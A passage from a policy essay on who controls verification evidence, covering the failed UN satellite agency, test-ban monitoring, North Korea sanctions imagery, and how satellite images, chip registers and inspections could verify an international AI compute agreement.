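In December 1978, the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the plan, with 18 abstentions, including the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1982, it voted 126 to 9 to continue work on how to set up the agency, with 11 abstentions. The Soviet Union voted against, and the United States abstained again.

The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable", according to Dorn. It objected that members would struggle to agree on decisions and on who could see the data, that the agency would cost too much, and that the parties to an agreement were best placed to verify it. It also said that analysts often need information from many other sources to interpret an image. The Panel's experience with the new reactor at Yongbyon supports that point.

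The Soviet Union questioned the agency's legal status and objected that it would monitor countries without any link to a disarmament agreement. The United States had a similar objection, because it wanted verification to fit the needs of specific agreements.

Dorn (1986) argues in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* that another reason the two governments did not cooperate was that the agency would have broken their monopoly on surveillance. Stansfield Turner, who was director of the CIA when the United States opposed the plan, later admitted that it had wanted "exclusive control over the data". He came to think the opposition had been a mistake.

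Doyle instead thinks cost most likely defeated the plan. Cost may explain why nobody built the satellites, but it does not fully explain why the UN never opened the much cheaper centre. In 1989 France proposed a low-cost agency that would only process images from existing satellites, and that proposal failed too. The superpowers' wish to keep control therefore seems at least as important as cost.

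Even with its own satellites, the agency would have needed someone to decide where to point them. The experts wanted the agency's independence guaranteed so that its analyses would be objective, but left the details of its charter for later. If the Security Council had controlled it, Russia could have vetoed its work on North Korea, as it vetoed the Panel's renewal in 2024. If a majority of all UN members had controlled it, no single country could have blocked its work, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have been even less likely to join.

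Turner suggested a compromise in which the United States would give an international agency images from US satellites. The United States could withhold some images to protect a secret method, but would have to supply others regularly, regardless of whom they embarrassed. It would still control the supply, though a regular schedule would make it easier to notice when images stopped arriving.

### The test ban network

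Unlike the Panel, the organisation that prepares for the worldwide ban on nuclear tests has a monitoring system built for its own purpose. Baker describes a network of about 300 stations that detect pressure waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions. The organisation sends the data to all its member states, so a government that doubts the organisation's analysis can do its own. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

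The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty has not entered into force, but countries that host its stations can still interrupt the data. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles stopped transmitting. Stations in other countries kept working, and the gap was conspicuous because every member normally received the Russian data.

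Sanctions monitors could copy the test ban system's rule that everyone gets the data, but its network of stations would be harder to copy. Vibrations from a large underground explosion travel through the Earth to many stations at once, without anyone having to point them at the site. A satellite records a tanker only if the satellite passes overhead at the right time. Copernicus is the closest equivalent because it collects images routinely and gives them to everyone, but its images are too coarse to identify an individual tanker.

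### When several suppliers fail together

A monitor is safer with several suppliers than with one, but how much safer depends on whether the suppliers stop for the same reasons. Suppose a monitor needs an image of a port in a particular week, and each supplier in an allied country is unavailable 10 per cent of the time. In 4 per cent of weeks, a crisis makes all of these suppliers restrict their images together. At other times they fail independently, for example because their satellites are busy.

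| Suppliers available to the monitor | Chance that none can provide the image |
|---|---|
| One allied supplier | 10% |
| Two allied suppliers | 4.4% |
| Three allied suppliers | 4.0% |
| Three allied suppliers and one Chinese supplier | 2.0% |

The third allied supplier adds little, because it cannot help in a crisis that stops all the allied suppliers at once. The last row assumes that the Chinese supplier refuses half of all requests, for reasons unrelated to the crisis, so adding it halves the remaining risk. If all three allied suppliers failed independently, the chance of losing the image would be only 0.1 per cent.

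The numbers are invented, and the assumption about China would often be wrong. A Chinese company might refuse every request for an image of a Chinese port, and it might stop selling images of Korea in a crisis that involved Chinese forces.

Suppliers in different countries could fail together for several reasons:

- The United States could ask its allies to restrict images, as it did with Copernicus.
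- Cloud could block every optical satellite, though radar would still work.
- A government could buy exclusive rights from several companies at once.
- The monitor could lose its own budget or mandate.

The Panel lost its mandate while Planet and Maxar were still selling images, so more suppliers would not have saved it.

For sanctions on North Korea, the most useful combination would be free Sentinel images for routine monitoring, high-resolution optical and radar images from at least two allied countries, and Chinese images where a company would sell them. The monitor should also download important images as soon as they appear, in case a supplier later closes its archive.

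## Who would control the evidence for an AI agreement

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI. Companies train their strongest models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so the proposals mostly limit the chips, the data centres or the amount of computing used to train a model. A government that accepted such limits would want to check that its rivals complied, and commercial satellites could help by monitoring the data centres. But the United States and China, the two countries an agreement would need most, each have power over some of the satellite companies.

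### What a satellite shows of a data centre

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, explains in its *Methodology* how its analysts recognise a data centre from above. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. In China the substation is often inside a building, so analysts look for the cables coming out of the building.

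Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, but the small fans on some cooling units are visible only in images sharper than 30 centimetres.

Construction is the easiest thing to follow. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. The metal frame did not seem close to complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but others could check the progress of the work without relying on the company's account.

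Images of the foundations, taken before the roof covers them, may also show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

Heat can reveal a running data centre. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Commercial thermal images have improved since then. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite with a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which would put about 57 pixels along a 200-metre hall. But Wasil and colleagues listed ways to hide the heat, such as building underground or pumping it into a large body of water.

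### What it cannot show

Heat shows that a data centre is running but not what it is computing. An agreement might ban companies from training powerful new models but let them keep running existing ones, and both activities can use the same chips and produce similar heat.

It may even be unclear whether a building contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. At the time, other kinds of computing used more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity.

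Suppose an analyst checks 500 data centres, roughly Scher and Thiergart's figure for sites above 10 megawatts worldwide, and five of them are undeclared AI sites. If the analyst judges each one correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 54 will look suspicious, but only four or five of those will be real violations. The results would help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but they would be weak grounds for accusing a government.

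Epoch AI's later work suggests that Scher and Thiergart were too pessimistic about the largest sites. AI chips produce so much heat in a small space that their buildings need unusually heavy cooling. Epoch concluded that two of the three zones at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia had enough cooling for AI and the third did not. But a government that broke an agreement would try to hide its data centre, which Huawei was not doing.

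A state could hide its AI chips by spreading them over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart estimated that 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They thought a state could probably hide a cluster of that size and link it to others to train one model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A single cluster of 5,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, would reach that limit in about six days, so a run could start and finish between two satellite images.

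The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 18 American homes, so no satellite could find them. The draft sets the limit at this level because weaker clusters would take a long time to do any harm. Even 16 H100s would need two years at full theoretical speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

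For these reasons, the proposals give satellite images a supporting role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of checks: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. It lists satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, because a determined state could evade them.

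But evasion also carries risks. A government that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and an employee might reveal the project.

A report from the Federation of American Scientists is more optimistic about images but also recommends them as only one part of verification. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data centre project, so the two organisations' favourable views of the method are not fully independent.

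### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of similar products.
3. Add up the units and subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the power available to the computers.
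4. Work out which chips the site probably uses, based on which chips its owner has and when the site opened.
5. Divide the computers' power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the equipment.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from a permit document.

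Some estimates are less accurate than this. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch had also used those figures to adjust the model, so the range may overstate the model's accuracy. More broadly, Epoch estimates that its figure for the computers' power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

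Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook one type of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. The method also does not work on Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to the campus in Inner Mongolia, using seven high-resolution images. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch treated these smears, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that a building was in use. By August 2026 it judged that three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts for their computers and computing power equal to 81,000 H100s.

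With an error factor of 1.4, the campus could have between 121 and 238 megawatts. If an agreement capped each site at 200 megawatts, this estimate could not show whether Huawei had exceeded the cap.

Images also do not establish who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger data centre elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

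Epoch depends on much the same suppliers as the Panel did. It buys most of its high-resolution images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus through a reseller, SkyWatch. It also uses Google Earth and the EU's free Sentinel-2 images. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. It bases its world total on chip sales, so it could not have worked out from satellite images alone how much capacity was missing.

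### The accused would also control suppliers

The United States had power over the companies that photographed Yongbyon and wanted North Korea's violations exposed, while North Korea had no power over those companies. Under an AI agreement, the United States would sometimes accuse others of violations and sometimes be accused itself. It hosts many of the largest data centres and licenses Planet and Vantor. China also has large data centres, and Chinese companies such as Chang Guang have their own imaging satellites.

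The five most powerful AI data centres that Epoch AI lists are all American. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of that. The list may exaggerate the American lead, because Epoch started with the United States, where sites are easiest to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* shows that the database began with 13 sites, all of them American.

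### A suspected site in China

Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare every large AI data centre, and analysts notice undeclared buildings in Inner Mongolia with rows of cooling towers.

American spy satellites, the EU's Sentinels and commercial satellites run by Vantor, Planet, Airbus and Finland's ICEYE all pass over the region and could photograph the site, and China could not order their operators to stop. China's Chang Guang could photograph it too, but would probably refuse to sell the images.

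The United States could withhold more of the commercial images than China could. It might do so to protect a trade negotiation, or it might ask for restrictions across much of East Asia during a military crisis over Taiwan, as it did across the Middle East in 2026. Airbus might then be the only remaining source of very sharp optical images independent of both governments, unless European governments had also agreed to restrictions.

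China would have more control over evidence from the ground. Epoch used a local government announcement to estimate when one of Horinger's buildings would open. It estimated the size of another from a reported figure for how full the area's computer racks were. Officials could stop publishing such details, perhaps as quietly as Chinese suppliers cut off ship-tracking data in 2021.

China might answer that the buildings are an ordinary data centre for online shopping or video, and a picture of the roof could not disprove this. The United States might have better evidence from spies or intercepted messages, but it would have to ask other governments to trust that evidence. A published Airbus image would at least let them confirm that the buildings exist and that the fans are turning. The dispute would then be about what is inside, which China could settle by admitting inspectors.

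### The same site in the United States

Now put the same undeclared buildings in Ohio and make China the accuser.

China's military satellites and the satellite company Chang Guang could both photograph the data centres. Chang Guang's half-metre images would show a site's main features, but not clearly enough to count the smallest fans, so any public estimate of the site's power might be rough. Military satellites may well take sharper images, but China would probably not publish the best ones.

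The US government could order or ask American companies to withhold their images, or pay for exclusive rights to them. Images of sites within the United States have been restricted before, including those of a Californian air base that were missing in 2026. If the data centre stood on a military base, Vantor's policy on such bases might always have prevented outside analysts from buying images of it.

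An ordinary commercial site would be much harder to hide, because other evidence is public. xAI, the company behind Colossus, had permission for 15 gas turbines at its first data centre in Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Photographs from a privately commissioned flight in April 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and the company began to remove the extra turbines. The local electricity utility had also published a satellite image with the site's substations marked. To hide such a site, the government would need the utility, the permit office and the neighbours to stay silent, as well as the satellite companies.

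China would have trouble getting its accusations believed because it would control the companies that supplied the images. Russia gave much the same reason for rejecting Western evidence about North Korea. American sanctions on Chang Guang would also stop most American researchers from buying its pictures to check them. China could best respond by publishing the coordinates and dates of the images, so anyone could look for the same buildings in Airbus's archive.

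Satellite images would matter more for the site in China, because there is less evidence from the ground there, but the United States would have more reason to withhold images of the site in Ohio.

Countries without spy satellites would find both cases difficult. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could rely on the United States and China to check each other, since each would want to expose the other's violations. But if each had caught the other in a breach, they might agree to keep quiet, and a third country could not tell whether they had found nothing or made a deal. Commercial satellite images would let that country check for itself, if companies were still willing to sell them.

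### Would a promise not to interfere cover a private company?

Under the treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a Coalition Technical Body would carry out the checks. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Both governments would presumably see most of the evidence the Technical Body collected. Other members could not count on seeing it unless the agreement guaranteed them access.

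The two governments would also use their own intelligence. The draft defines national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors) as capabilities "employed by Parties" to verify the agreement. Arms control treaties commonly forbid states from interfering with each other's national technical means. Wasil and colleagues recommended similar commitments for AI, modelled on the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

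Such a promise plainly forbids a government to blind or jam another state's satellite. It is less clear whether it would forbid a quiet request to Planet or Vantor. Under the draft's definition, the answer could depend on who the customer was:

| A government asks a satellite company to stop selling images to | Would a promise not to interfere forbid the request? |
|---|---|
| Another party that uses them to check the agreement | Arguably yes, because that party "employs" the images |
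| The Coalition Technical Body | Unclear, because the body serves the parties but is not one itself |
| Epoch AI or a newspaper | Probably not |
| Everyone, to protect troops | Disputed, because the request would affect other parties but has a separate purpose |

The party in the first row has the strongest case if it has no satellites of its own, because images from Airbus or Planet may be its only source of remote sensing. China would have a weaker case against a restriction on American images, because it has its own satellites and Vantor says it does not sell to Chinese customers.

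A government could also argue that a request to a company is not interference, because the company is free to refuse. The other parties might not be able to prove that the government had made a request. Planet and Vantor, for example, gave different accounts of what the US government had asked for during the Iran war.

A clearer clause would name the prohibited methods. Each party could promise not to order, ask or pay a company to withhold images of places that the agreement covers. Governments would probably insist on an exception for military operations. The clause could limit that exception to a stated area and a fixed number of days, and require a government to tell the other parties when it used the exception. The clause would not bind a company that withheld images on its own initiative.

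### Evidence held by chip makers

Because satellites may miss small or hidden data centres, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips in 2024, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. A register of serial numbers and owners would show where each chip was supposed to be.

A location check could test whether a chip is where its owner says by sending it a message from a server and timing the reply. Signals in a fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. The owner could delay the reply to make the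 chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another computer near Singapore, which would answer while the real chip sat in Beijing. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips of 2024 could protect their keys from the most capable states, and thought that secure new ones would take at least two years to develop. The check also fails if the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, though the missing reply would be a reason to inspect.

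Chip records could show things that images cannot, such as how many AI chips a company has bought. But they are harder for outsiders to check. If Vantor withholds a picture of a data centre, Airbus may have another, whereas only the manufacturer and the companies that handled a chip may know where it went.

Each government would also control only part of this evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia has told investors it is "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. Epoch believes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, and TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to put at least 160,000 of them in another data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei would hold the relevant records for these sites, and Nvidia's would show little about them.

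Nvidia's records might be more useful for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, since Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to overseas operations. They would also matter for American sites, where a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American company's records. Many American data centres use chips that Google or Amazon designed for itself, and at those sites the company under inspection would also have made the records.

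Foreign inspectors at the factories could reduce this problem by counting the chips themselves, but they could not easily count the millions that had already left.

### Keeping the evidence out of one government's hands

An agreement could guarantee the verifying body access to commercial satellite images. Each government would require its satellite companies, as a condition of their licences, to sell the body any image of a declared or suspected site at the normal price. The companies would also have to list every image they took of those sites, including any they withheld.

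Monitoring known sites would be fairly cheap. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent, sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch's database would cost about $1.2 million a year, a third of what the Panel requested for all its work in 2024. Searching for unknown sites would cost far more. Even at $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the price range, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million. Free Sentinel-2 images could narrow the search to places where builders had recently cleared land.

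Guaranteed access could still fail when the monitor needed it most. A government that had decided to break the agreement might also break its promise of access, and a company would probably obey the government that licensed it.

A shared archive would protect at least the older images. Companies would deposit a copy of each relevant image as soon as they took it, and the archive would have storage sites in several countries so that no single government could close it. This would be especially valuable for data centres, because nobody can photograph the foundations after the roof is on. Companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of each image on the day they took it. This is a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the image. If a company withheld an image for a year, others could still check that it had not changed.

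Using suppliers from different countries would help only if some were independent of the country under suspicion. For a site in China, the monitor would need images from outside China, preferably including some from outside the United States so that the accuser did not control them all. For a site in the United States, it would need images from outside the United States, preferably including some from outside China. European companies could supply images in both cases, which would make European governments' decisions unusually important. But China would have reason to doubt that these companies were fully independent, because the EU has already delayed some Sentinel images at Washington's request.

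None of these measures would show what was inside a building. Inspectors could see at once whether it held AI chips, and they could test a declaration without counting them all. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 500 elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips chosen at random from the list, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and checks at the doors could then show whether chips left between visits.

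But inspectors need permission to enter. In the 2025 draft, the Executive Council approves "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. Russia used a similar power to end the Panel. An agreement could avoid this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless the Council members other than the suspected country voted to stop it. In a Council of two, the accuser would decide alone, so the rule would work better with more members.

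A country could still refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation. Other governments could then respond without proving what was in the building. But a country might refuse because the site also handled military secrets, so inspectors would need a way to check the AI chips without seeing the rest.

The inspectors' nationality would also matter. American inspectors in China, or Chinese ones in the United States, could draw on their own intelligence agencies, but the host might suspect them of stealing technology. An international agency would raise less suspicion but would have to ask governments for intelligence, as the IAEA does. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that each country's verification office hire citizens of third countries to interview the staff.
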